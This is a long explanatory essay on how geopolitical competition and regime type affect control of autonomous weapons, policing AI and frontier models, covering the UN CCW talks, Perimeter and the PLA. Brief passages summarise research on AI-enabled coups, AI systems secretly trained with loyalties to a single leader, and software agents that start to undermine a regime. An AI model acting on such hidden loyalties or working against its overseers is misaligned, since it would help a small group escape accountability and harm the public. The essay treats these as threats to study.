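# Geopolitical Competition and the Control of AI and Robotics

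## What it means to control an autonomous system

Governments are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, police equipment and civilian machines, and someone has to decide how far people will direct, watch or be able to stop each system. Competition between states can lead a government to accept looser control than it would otherwise choose. For example, officials may want another year of tests on an armed drone but worry that a rival will field one sooner.

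Researchers disagree about how much the character of a government affects its choices. Some explain a state's choices by its regime type, meaning how the state is governed, from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. Others put more weight on the race, a competition in which each side values being first or ahead, so a side that spends time on safety may fall behind. Both explanations are about "control", a word with several meanings. For example, an army may own a weapon that works exactly as its engineers intended but have no firm rule about which officers may switch it on. The word "autonomous" is at least as ambiguous.

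### Autonomy by degrees

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, using software that responds to input from its sensors. This does not require modern AI. In 1916 the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. came up with an "electric dog" that followed light, and promised that the same principle would steer boats and torpedoes to their targets. In the 1980s the US Army fielded Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, and the US Navy fielded the Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects a ship at short range. Both can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than a person could.

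Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that the usual question about a weapon, "Is it autonomous?", is the wrong one because it demands a yes or a no. They would rather ask how autonomous the weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. The answer depends partly on the technology and partly on how people choose to use it.

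*What are LAWS?*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists land mines among the weapons with autonomous functions. Once someone has armed a mine, no person approves the explosion. Yet the mine has next to no discretion, since anything that trips the trigger sets it off. The ship's gun has more discretion, because its software must distinguish incoming missiles from other objects in the sky. A loitering weapon, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, can have even more. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other type of offensive weapon that could find and attack targets by itself, and even with these, people set the flying time, area and category of target in advance. Those limits matter a great deal because whoever launches a loitering weapon has to guess what will be in the search area forty minutes later, while a ship's crew knows roughly where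 its gun will shoot and at what.

Treating autonomy as a matter of degree makes laws harder to write, because a law must specify which weapons it covers and a court cannot apply a category like "fairly autonomous." It helps to look at which parts of an operation the machine performs.

### Where the machine sits in an operation

Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between the decision to start a military operation, the choice of targets during it, and the use of particular weapons against those targets. For example, political leaders might decide to strike a neighbour's missile forces. Over the following days, staff officers would go through satellite images and intercepted signals to list the launchers to hit. Operators would then send weapons against those launchers.

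Staff officers use decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. One example is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in a recent operation. Horowitz and Kahn insist that such software is not a weapon system. Operators use autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. An army can have either without the other. It might compile its target list with AI and send piloted aircraft, or compile the list by hand and send autonomous drones.

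The distinction seems right, but it leaves open how much the people actually decide. If an officer has to decide on a recommendation every thirty seconds, and the software has nearly always been right before, the officer will probably start approving them out of habit. Psychologists call this automation bias. A person still formally approves each strike, but the results may differ little from those of an autonomous weapon.

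### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves engagements or can intervene.

These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. A Patriot crew can run the same battery so that an operator approves every launch, or so that it fires unless an operator stops it. Most of the weapons that could attack by themselves in 2017 were defensive systems like the Patriot. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, their users meant them to fire by themselves, under supervision, only when a person would have too little time to react.

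The labels also draw attention to the moment of firing, when people may have exercised most of their control hours earlier. This issue came up in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade. In 2025 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law of war always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement indirectly and beforehand. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the negotiations, includes the question. The following year, Türkiye put on record that it did not read the negotiated text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

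### How the UN expert group characterised autonomous weapons

That text is the final report of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's remarks to delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report contains the group's first agreed characterisation of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), which members deliberately avoided calling a definition.

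The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The word "identify" had been added to and removed from earlier drafts. Some delegations feared that it would narrow the scope, presumably because a person who has told the weapon what to look for could be said to have already identified the target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair responded by adding a provision that setting a target's parameters does not exclude a system from the characterisation. Under the draft, a weapon used only to damage objects or to injure people is also still covered.

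Before the adoption, in den Bosch read out how the group understood its text, and the United Nations transcript of the session records two relevant points. The characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. It also excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves picked the target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. An officer who sends a weapon against the tank column at the bridge has chosen the targets, so the exclusion applies. If the officer instead sends it against any tank in the valley, the weapon selects which tanks to attack and falls within the characterisation.

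Several states disliked the exception. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland called it a loophole because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. By then, the column may have left the bridge, and an ambulance may have joined it. Bangladesh wanted the wording changed to "a group of specific targets" so that a person would have to determine every target. The chair kept "specific group" and relied on the recorded understanding to stop anyone from reading it as just a category.

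Read literally, the capability test seems to cover a Patriot battery even when the crew approves every launch. The December draft left room to exclude certain types of system later, and the whole characterisation is provisional. The test is still useful for description because it sets a threshold on the scale that Horowitz and Kahn describe, but it does not measure how well anyone controls a weapon past that threshold.

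### Three kinds of control

Control of an autonomous system can be strong or weak in at least three ways. *Technical control* means the system does what its operators intend, and they can predict, correct and stop it. *Command control* means the leadership decides when and how to use the system, and subordinates cannot use it without authorization. *Public accountability* means courts, legislatures, the press or voters can learn how the state uses the system and impose consequences.

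The negotiators' drafts address all of these, but very unevenly. On technical control, the GGE on LAWS draft says states should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in good time and that it cannot significantly rewrite its own mission. The draft also calls for a responsible chain of command. It holds states and individuals accountable under international law, but the investigations it calls for are "internal", so a defence ministry could satisfy that provision by examining its own conduct behind closed doors. The final report covers technical control in less detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. A month earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working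 Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called requirements for testing and adequate predictability essential for human control to be meaningful.

An autonomous system can be under full technical and command control and still lack public accountability. Imagined as an example, a robot with a rifle patrols the square in front of a presidential palace. It never misreads a scene, follows every order and halts immediately when told to, so technical control is as good as engineering can make it. Command control is also complete, because the robot accepts orders only under the president's personal key, and no general can deploy it and no mutinous lieutenant can redirect it. But there is no public accountability, since no judge can demand its records, parliament has no say over it, and newspapers that write about it lose their licences. One evening the president orders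 it to fire on a crowd, and it fires without any malfunction or disobedience. The robot's reliability and obedience allowed the president to bring about the shooting alone.

The loop terms miss the problem entirely. If the president approves each shot, this robot has a human in the loop.

A different robot would create different problems. If its camera mistakes umbrellas for rifles, it kills people the president never meant to harm, which is a technical failure. If any captain with a handset can direct it, one may one day use it against the president. If the original robot, which is accurate and well guarded, is in a country where a court can seize its logs and a legislature can remove the minister responsible, the same order is still possible, but whoever gives it risks a trial.

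A state cannot always strengthen one kind of control without affecting another. The president's exclusive key works only while the radio link works. If someone jams the link, the robot must either stay idle or follow standing orders, which return discretion to the software. A court also depends on the engineers, because it cannot reconstruct a shooting if the robot keeps no record.

The CCW text would barely apply to this robot, because it covers armed conflict. Human Rights Watch points out that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of war), while earlier wording covered all international law. A president policing a square in peacetime is bound by human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. The ICRC warns that states that develop autonomous weapons against people may also use them in law enforcement, and thinks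 this would probably be incompatible with those rules.

### Weapons, civilian robots and frontier models

Harm is a weapon's purpose, so controlling one is largely a matter of who may order that harm and against whom. A delivery robot or a surgical arm harms people mostly by accident, so no head of state needs to authorise its use. Controlling it depends on whether the manufacturer tested it properly, whether a regulator can withdraw it and who pays the injured. Military and civilian systems may use much the same hardware. An armed patrol robot with its rifle removed is security equipment that a shopping centre might rent.

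A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, poses a harder technical problem than a ship's gun. Engineers can test the gun against the kinds of missile it will meet, but nobody can list in advance everything a model might do when millions of people use it for millions of different tasks. It is also less clear whether the model's "operator" is the developer, the company that builds a product on it, or the person typing.

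Horowitz and Kahn therefore treat the safety of frontier AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons as separate problems. They argue that software running on a weapon in the field needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They do not yet see what a large language model would add to such a weapon, and it would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works. They think confusing the two problems has already done damage and contributed to the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, in which the two sides meant different things by "autonomous weapons."

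Their separation is most convincing for the weapon itself. A general-purpose model is much better suited to choosing targets, which involves reading reports and ranking options. An officer may then be approving strikes recommended by a model whose behavior its own developers cannot fully predict.

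## The case that authoritarian states will control autonomous systems less

Many people who worry about autonomous weapons worry most about dictators having them, because they expect an authoritarian government to hand more over to machines than a democracy would and to answer to fewer people for the results. A dictator has to fear that soldiers will refuse an order, which is a reason to use machines instead. A dictator also faces no independent court or newspaper, hears less about what goes wrong, and can ignore a public that objects.

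### Soldiers may refuse, and machines do not

In May 1989 the Chinese leadership ordered troops into Beijing to end the protests around Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead soldiers into the city, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. The army went in under other officers and killed at least hundreds of people. But a ruler cannot count on refusals staying isolated. The political science site Good Authority noted in 2019 that the armies of Algeria and Sudan had abandoned their rulers during protests that year.

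Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, argued in March 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, that such weapons could free a dictator from relying on people to carry out violence. Roff draws on work by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, who hold that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in power. A leader who rules by violence has to keep the people who carry it out content with money or status, but a weapon that finds and attacks people by itself needs no such reward. If a leader linked these weapons to software that tracks faces, movements and social media posts, the combined system could replace a large police force. The leader could then intimidate the coalition too, instead of rewarding it. A dictatorship would not have to develop the weapons, since it could buy them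 openly or on the black market once advanced militaries had them.

Michael Horowitz argued in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, July 2016) that the debate about military robots had focused too much on rich democracies, largely because the United States used so many drones. The Bulletin's one-line summary was that a dictator who distrusts the people in the army can still trust a machine. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) still counts the type of government among the factors that could affect how far nuclear-armed states automate, because autocracies distrust their populations and often their armed forces.

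*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea from weapons to AI in general. It observes that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many other people, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group could seize power without them. The report warns about AI systems built to be loyal to a single leader, and about loyalties secretly trained into a system.

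Research on why soldiers defect gives this some support. Good Authority lists officers' material interests, offers of immunity for past abuses, and what officers expect their colleagues to do as factors. Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, whose work appears in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, puts particular weight on those expectations and thinks it a mistake to read a mutiny mainly as a sign of old grievances. Tunisia in 2011 shows how much expectations can matter. General Rachid Ammar is usually said to have refused President Ben Ali's order to fire on protesters, but according to New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*, he testified that no such order came and called the story a false rumour. People believed it during the last days of the uprising and it affected what happened, but it would not have changed how robots behaved.

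Authoritarian rulers do have a motive to replace unreliable soldiers, but that does not mean they want weapons that decide for themselves. A reader replying to Roff's post pointed out that remotely operated riot-control robots would provide much of the same benefit. A government would need fewer operators than riot police, could keep digital records of everything they did, and could put them in a few buildings under the watch of a handful of armed loyalists. With no officers on the street to protect, the robots could also use less lethal force and so create fewer martyrs. A person would still approve every use of force, and the ruler would be much safer from mutiny.

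The Soviet Union's best-known experiment with automation, the Perimeter system, also left the launch decision to people. It was meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, it would have checked for a response from the General Staff after detecting an attack and, if none came, passed launch authority to local commanders. People disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Horowitz argues more generally that militaries want full control of their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and so have strong incentives not to delegate that control to machines. He admits that Russia may be a large exception, because President Putin has described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon.

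A dictator who replaces people with AI might also be exchanging one kind of unreliability for another. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that highly autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states keep people in line partly by punishing them and partly by winning them over, and neither method works on a software agent that starts to undermine the regime. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* similarly argued that whoever takes power with AI has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. These objections apply mostly to very capable general-purpose agents, and hardly at all to a patrol robot with a short list of permitted actions, which is probably what a cautious autocrat would buy.

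### Courts, parliaments and the press

In a democracy, courts, legislatures and the press can hold the armed forces to account for a weapon's failures. The Patriot missile system is a modest example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, which Horowitz attributes to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. One of the aircraft was British, and the British defence ministry published findings from its inquiry the following year. The Russian and Chinese defence ministries seem very unlikely to do the same.

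Such accountability depends on somebody outside the armed forces finding out. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems that governments, police or armies use: a network of licence-plate cameras in the United States, police vans with facial recognition in the United Kingdom, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, the Israeli military's target-identification system Lavender, the Chinese police platform that monitors Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and the facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary a good deal with the type of government, but found no clear pattern.

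Amsterdam's system is the best evidence for democratic restraint. Developers found in testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch or had non-Western nationalities. Outside evaluators examined it, the city disclosed the results of its pilot, and officials dismantled it after a series of bias audits. None of the other five systems has been formally ended in this way, though Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, partly because of international pressure.

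Information about oversight and safeguards was scarcest for the Chinese system, the Russian system and Lavender, Israel's military system. Israel is a democracy, so this seems to weaken the argument, though it may show only that armies are more secretive than welfare offices. Only one of the six systems is military, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of democratic government from the effect of secrecy. Sania and colleagues also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that counteract them for later research, which may make democracies and autocracies look more alike than they are. Much of their information about Lavender comes from investigative journalism, which would be much riskier in Xinjiang.

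Governments can also get around courts without secrecy. Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras are in more than 6,000 American cities, and the businesses and homeowners' associations that buy them own the data. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing between private owners and police gave federal agencies a way around state laws. Police must record why they search the database, but they often enter something so vague that an audit is useless. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data is more direct, exempting law enforcement and the intelligence services from its restrictions. An American state can at least try to stop the informal sharing, although the company, the police and the camera owners can each say that someone else is responsible.

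### Faults that nobody reports

Suppose a test officer finds that a new armed drone mistakes tractors for tanks, but the general in charge has already told the president that it works. An officer who expects to be punished for bad news will report that the test went well. The president, believing the drone is reliable, then orders it into use without having chosen to accept the risk.

The Soviet Union provides two examples of this. In 1983 its Oko early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for an incomplete log, and that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people responsible for the system. The other example is the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Three years earlier, engineers at another power station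 had noticed that inserting the control rods in that type of reactor could briefly increase its power. The designers did not correct the fault in time, and the operating instructions did not properly warn the operators.

Petrov's case also counts against the argument, because an officer in a closed autocracy did contradict the machine. People in democracies also have reasons to keep quiet, such as a promotion or a contract. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has described evidence that US officers can approve AI-enhanced technologies they do not trust. The Israeli army's official account was that analysts verified Lavender's recommendations against international law, but investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe checks of about 20 seconds on whether the target was male.

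A hidden fault in an autonomous system can come out in more ways in a democracy, where a whistleblower might go to a newspaper or a contractor's rival to a legislator. A dictator can employ inspectors and informers, but they depend on the same ruler as the people they monitor and may fear the same punishment. Automatic logs would help because they don't rely on someone being willing to report a fault, but the officials who read them still fear for their jobs.

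The argument from hidden failures is probably more convincing for systems that rarely face a real test. If an army launches thousands of cheap drones a week and half of them miss, subordinates who flatter their leaders cannot hide it for long. But a nuclear early-warning system may go decades without a real attack to detect, so a fault in it can stay hidden until the system is needed.

### A public the leader can ignore

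The Moscow metro introduced its facial-recognition system as a modern way to pay fares. According to Sania and colleagues, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests by 2022. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before large holidays, when no protest was under way. The system has kept expanding, and passengers who dislike it cannot vote out the people responsible. If they protested against it, the same cameras could identify them.

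But the authorities still presented it as a convenience. Autocrats generally try to appear legitimate, because force is expensive and does not always work. Roff accepted that terror rarely lasts and that people might rise up even against automated repression. Their success would depend on the regime's technology and on its access to free resources or foreign aid, which let it manage without the people's cooperation.

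The argument also assumes that voters in a democracy would object and that their objections would have an effect. Opinion surveys can test the first assumption. On the second, the American licence-plate network and the British facial-recognition vans were both still expanding when Sania and colleagues studied them. Public objection seems to work best when it reaches an official who can end the programme, as it did in Amsterdam, whereas a voter who wants the American cameras gone would have to persuade thousands of separate customers of the network.

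In Moscow, the software picks out a face and a police officer makes the arrest. In Xinjiang, investigators found that despite the advanced cameras, the platform used fairly simple rules to mark people for detention, and the police still had to detain them. These decision-support systems have replaced many of the people who watch, but not the ones who use force, so neither government has yet acquired the robot police force that Roff described.

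### Elected leaders with the same motive

The refusing-soldier argument also applies to elected leaders. A president who wants to ignore a court ruling or stay in office after losing an election needs people to carry out illegal orders, and may well expect them to refuse. That president has the same reason as a dictator to prefer a machine. *AI-enabled coups* explicitly covers this possibility and treats established democracies as vulnerable too.

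Autocrats and democratic leaders differ more in their opportunity to use a robot force against people than in their motive. A president in a working democracy has to get the force through procurement, a budget vote and legal review before using it, and at each stage somebody may ask whose orders it will follow. An autocrat can skip most of these steps. However, a less scrupulous president could later inherit a force that the legislature approved for border patrol or riot control. The reader who answered Roff in 2016 also raised this problem, and asked what would regulate the commands given to automated security forces in a democracy. Cryptography might help, for example by making a robot accept certain orders only if several officials sign them. The reader thought overseeing the programming of very powerful AI systems would be much harder.

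The motive grows with a leader's distrust of the people who carry out orders. That distrust is common in autocracies, but an autocrat with a loyal army has less of it than an elected leader planning a coup.

### Keeping the ability to refuse

If machines remove a check that human soldiers used to provide, democracies could try to build it back in. Under the law of war, a superior's order does not excuse soldiers who obey it knowing it is unlawful. The military manuals of Belgium, India, Kuwait and the United Kingdom, among others, include a duty to disobey illegal orders. Kuwait is not a democracy, so the written rule does not distinguish democracies from authoritarian states, but they may differ in how they treat a soldier who relies on it.

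One proposal is for democracies to build this duty into their use of military AI, to offset the advantages autocracies gain from unrestricted data collection and fewer scruples. The software would check orders against the law of war and, if one looked unlawful, warn the operator or refuse to carry it out. Operators would also be free to reject the software's recommendations, as Petrov did. Developers would have to offer at least one alternative way of modelling the same data, and civilians would take part in the design as far as secrecy allowed. The hope is that an army used to argument would catch more errors and adapt faster, and so fight more effectively as well as more lawfully.

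The argument for letting operators question recommendations is more persuasive than the argument for software that refuses orders. Operators who can question a recommendation without ruining their careers are a real safeguard, and one that an autocracy would find hard to copy. But software that refuses orders has to assess whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and lawyers disagree about that even when they know the facts. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could exploit it. The design also deliberately gives commanders less control over the weapon, which few generals will like. The claim that questioning recommendations wins battles is still speculative, and officers under time pressure may have little chance to question anything.

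A ruler who wants obedient machines would leave out the refusal function and would still have both technical control and command control. The case against authoritarian states is therefore mainly about public accountability, because their rulers would no longer need people who might refuse an order and never had to answer to courts or voters. The argument from hidden failures is the exception, because a leader who never hears about a fault cannot correct it, which weakens technical control.

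## The case that authoritarian states will control them more tightly

A ruler who replaces unreliable soldiers with machines still has to trust the people who operate the machines. A plotter who wants to turn an infantry regiment against the ruler has to win over its officers and hope that the ranks follow, but may need only the codes to turn a regiment of armed robots. The software might also break down at the wrong moment or come under the control of a foreign intelligence service. On this view, fear of rivals makes autocrats more cautious about autonomous weapons than elected leaders are, and they will keep lethal decisions in as few hands as possible rather than leave them to subordinates or software. Political scientists worked out much of this reasoning for nuclear weapons.

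### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the leadership orders its use, because an enemy who thinks a surprise attack could disable the arsenal has a reason to try one. It must also never go off by accident or without authority. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma and pointed out that measures that help meet one requirement can make it harder to meet the other. For example, a permissive action link keeps an American warhead inert until someone enters the right code. It will stop a thief or a rogue officer, but also a loyal officer whose headquarters was destroyed before it could send the code.

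Some governments resolve the dilemma through assertive command, in which political leaders keep the decision, and often the weapons themselves, under their own control. Others use delegative command, in which officers in the field hold the weapons and have some freedom to decide when to use them. Feaver proposed in 1992 that the choice depends on relations between the leadership and the army. According to Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, Feaver expected stable relations to produce delegative command and volatile ones to produce assertive command. Past coups and extraordinary measures that politicise the army both count as volatility. If Feaver is right, an autocrat who fears the generals can be expected to keep tight control of the weapons.

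Autonomous weapons require leaders to delegate decisions to software as well as to officers. With a loitering weapon, a leader has to decide which officers may launch it and what the software may attack once it is in the air. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes pre-delegation as authorising military action in advance without knowing exactly when and how it will happen, and argues that defenders against fast cyberattacks may need some such authority. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon similarly authorises action in advance, but gives the authority to a program.

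Unauthorized use is also harder to rule out for a drone than for a warhead in a guarded bunker. An enemy can recover a crashed drone, study its software and look for a way to take over the others. A cautious ruler might insist on short flights and require the drone to shut down if it loses a signal, accepting that jamming will then disarm it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a ruler can personally guard the codes for a few hundred warheads but cannot approve each of the several thousand drones that an army launches in a day. Feaver's reasoning probably applies best to long-range missiles and to armed robots stationed near the capital. It applies least to cheap drones at the front, which can hardly threaten the ruler.

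Strict rules can also backfire. Feaver told the senators about a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find work-arounds that the commanders may not know about. An autocrat who reserves every decision may therefore have less control over subordinates in practice than on paper.

### India and Pakistan

Feaver had almost no data on new nuclear powers in 1992. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which let Arceneaux check the proposition against them, and it failed in both cases.

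India keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, mostly in civilian hands, and arming a weapon takes two codes entered at the same time. Feaver's reasoning implies delegative command there, because India's army has not attempted a coup since independence. Pakistan's forces can assemble their weapons quickly, and field commanders reportedly receive launch authority during a crisis. By the same reasoning, Pakistan should have the tighter system, because military rulers governed it for most of its nuclear history. The United States has tried to supply Pakistan with protective technology, but Pakistan has been reluctant to adopt it for fear that American components could disable the arsenal.

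Arceneaux's explanation is that an army that intervenes in politics can write its own procedures, and it prefers weapons that are ready to fire. Two countries are a small sample, but the explanation exposes a gap in the argument about autocrats, which is that "authoritarian" covers both generals who rule with the army and party leaders who rule by keeping it in check. The generals have much less to fear from delegating to the army.

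Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, argues that states differ in when they hand nuclear weapons to soldiers, since any state that means to fire them must do so at some point. It may happen in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one, depending on the combination of a stronger enemy nearby, threats to the regime at home and the army's autonomy. The same could be true of autonomous weapons. A state might require a person to approve every strike in peacetime and loosen that requirement on the first day of a war, so its peacetime rules would be a poor guide to its wartime conduct.

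### The Party and the gun

China is probably the most important case for this argument, because its army answers to the Communist Party under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing has built an AI commander that directs every branch of the People's Liberation Army in computer war games, but has confined it to simulations. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* links that limit to the principle, under which the Party's Central Military Commission holds supreme authority over the real army.

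The military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, usually gives a different reason for keeping people in charge. Jaehwan Lim, in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), searched more than 145,000 of its articles by keyword. The number stating outright that a human commander, not AI, has the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, growing somewhat faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. The writers mostly argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Operational arguments outnumber arguments about Party control by well over twenty to one. Lim warns against reading too much into that ratio, because the PLA does not treat professional responsibility and Party control as separate. The counts also reflect only what the institution is willing to print, which may differ from what officers privately believe.

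Chinese specialists writing for each other express more doubt about the technology. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focuses on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Some authors worried that people might lose control of AI systems. Others worried that an enemy could contaminate the training data or seize control of a system, and that the PLA might not know whether anyone had broken into its networks. An earlier CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 found similar concern that cyberattacks could threaten command systems.

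These are the fears autocrats are said to have, but they are not unique to autocrats. Bresnick points out that the US military shares many of these concerns, and engineers in any country would probably raise them. The Chinese authors may also have censored themselves or known little about secret programmes, so their articles are weak evidence of what President Xi Jinping thinks.

China's weapons suggest that its caution is mainly about the final decision to fire. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025), a system from the arms maker Norinco sent out drones, tracked targets and drew up strike plans during a PLA exercise. A company video claimed that the system did almost everything autonomously except give the command to fire. That would satisfy a ruler who wants a person to authorise each attack, although automation bias could make the approval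 a formality. The analyst Larry Wortzel, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), sees an "aggressive push" towards autonomy in PLA writings about the operational and tactical levels, and fears that an adversary could misjudge which decisions people still make.

Distrust of officers could also lead a ruler to rely on AI *more*. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and Xi has now lost five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA procurement requests for command, surveillance and targeting technology. In a separate article that Lim discusses, the same researchers suggest that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want decision-support software to compensate for inexperienced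 officers.

If so, Xi could shift discretion from commanders to software. But procurement requests show only what the PLA wants to buy. Bresnick also raises the possibility, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, that an army that centralises its decisions may gain little from faster advice. An officer who receives a recommendation in seconds may still have to wait an hour for permission to follow it.

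### Perimeter

The Soviet Union combined highly centralised command with automation decades earlier. In Horowitz's account of the Perimeter system, launch authority would have passed to local commanders after an attack. Bruce Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), which draws on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, describes a more automatic process. In a crisis, the General Staff would send part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. If equipment there then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would assemble a launch order and send it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. Those rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending the order to fire directly to the missiles. A small team at the station had to carry out some mechanical steps, but the missiles' crews had no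 part in the launch.

Other testimony suggests that the Soviet leadership considered going further and decided against it. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer whose interview appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), said he and his subordinates had designed a fully automatic trigger. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and according to Surikov nobody built it. The record is the interviewer's summary, written from notes, so its details deserve some caution.

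If Blair and Surikov are both right, the Soviet leadership kept a few people at the centre and was willing to bypass everyone below them. That is a counterexample to the claim that autocrats avoid automation, though it is consistent with the claim that they avoid trusting subordinates.

The United States faced the same danger of losing its leaders in a first strike. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The democracy relied more on its officers than the autocracy did, which relied more on equipment that the General Staff had to switch on. This fits Feaver's reasoning quite well if a machine counts as an alternative to a subordinate, though the comparison covers only two countries.

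### Elected leaders and casualties

The matching claim about democracies is that voters punish leaders for dead soldiers, so elected leaders have a reason to send machines. A dictator who controls the press and holds no real elections faces less political risk from the same deaths. Democracies might therefore adopt autonomous weapons fastest and use them most freely.

Armed drones provide a little evidence for this. In a master's thesis, *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)*, Büyüksavaş (2021) expected countries with more accountable leaders to own more of them. The data partly supported that expectation in comparisons across levels of democracy, but showed no significant differences among types of authoritarian government. The figures come from imports and exports that governments report voluntarily to the United Nations, so they leave out drones that a country builds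 for its own forces. This could distort the results considerably, because some of the leading users are also manufacturers.

Wanting to avoid casualties is a reason to take the pilot out of the aircraft, but a remotely operated drone already does that while a person still chooses every target. Casualty aversion becomes a reason for autonomy when the enemy jams the radio link, or when an army wants to fly more drones than it has operators. A democracy might therefore adopt autonomous weapons in steps, first using remote control to protect its soldiers and later loosening human control to keep the drones useful.

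Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start because attackers will suffer fewer casualties and their leaders will face less political backlash. A strong state could invade a weak one with less protest at home. Leaders of equally matched states might risk small clashes that then escalate. The argument holds even if the weapons kill fewer civilians in each war, because the number of wars could rise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to require a significant human presence on the battlefield, partly so that attackers still risk casualties and the political backlash they bring.

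This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how leaders behave. It is plausible for a small intervention far from home, where soldiers' deaths may be the main thing voters notice. It is less convincing for a war between major powers, which would threaten the attacker's own cities and economy however few soldiers it sent.

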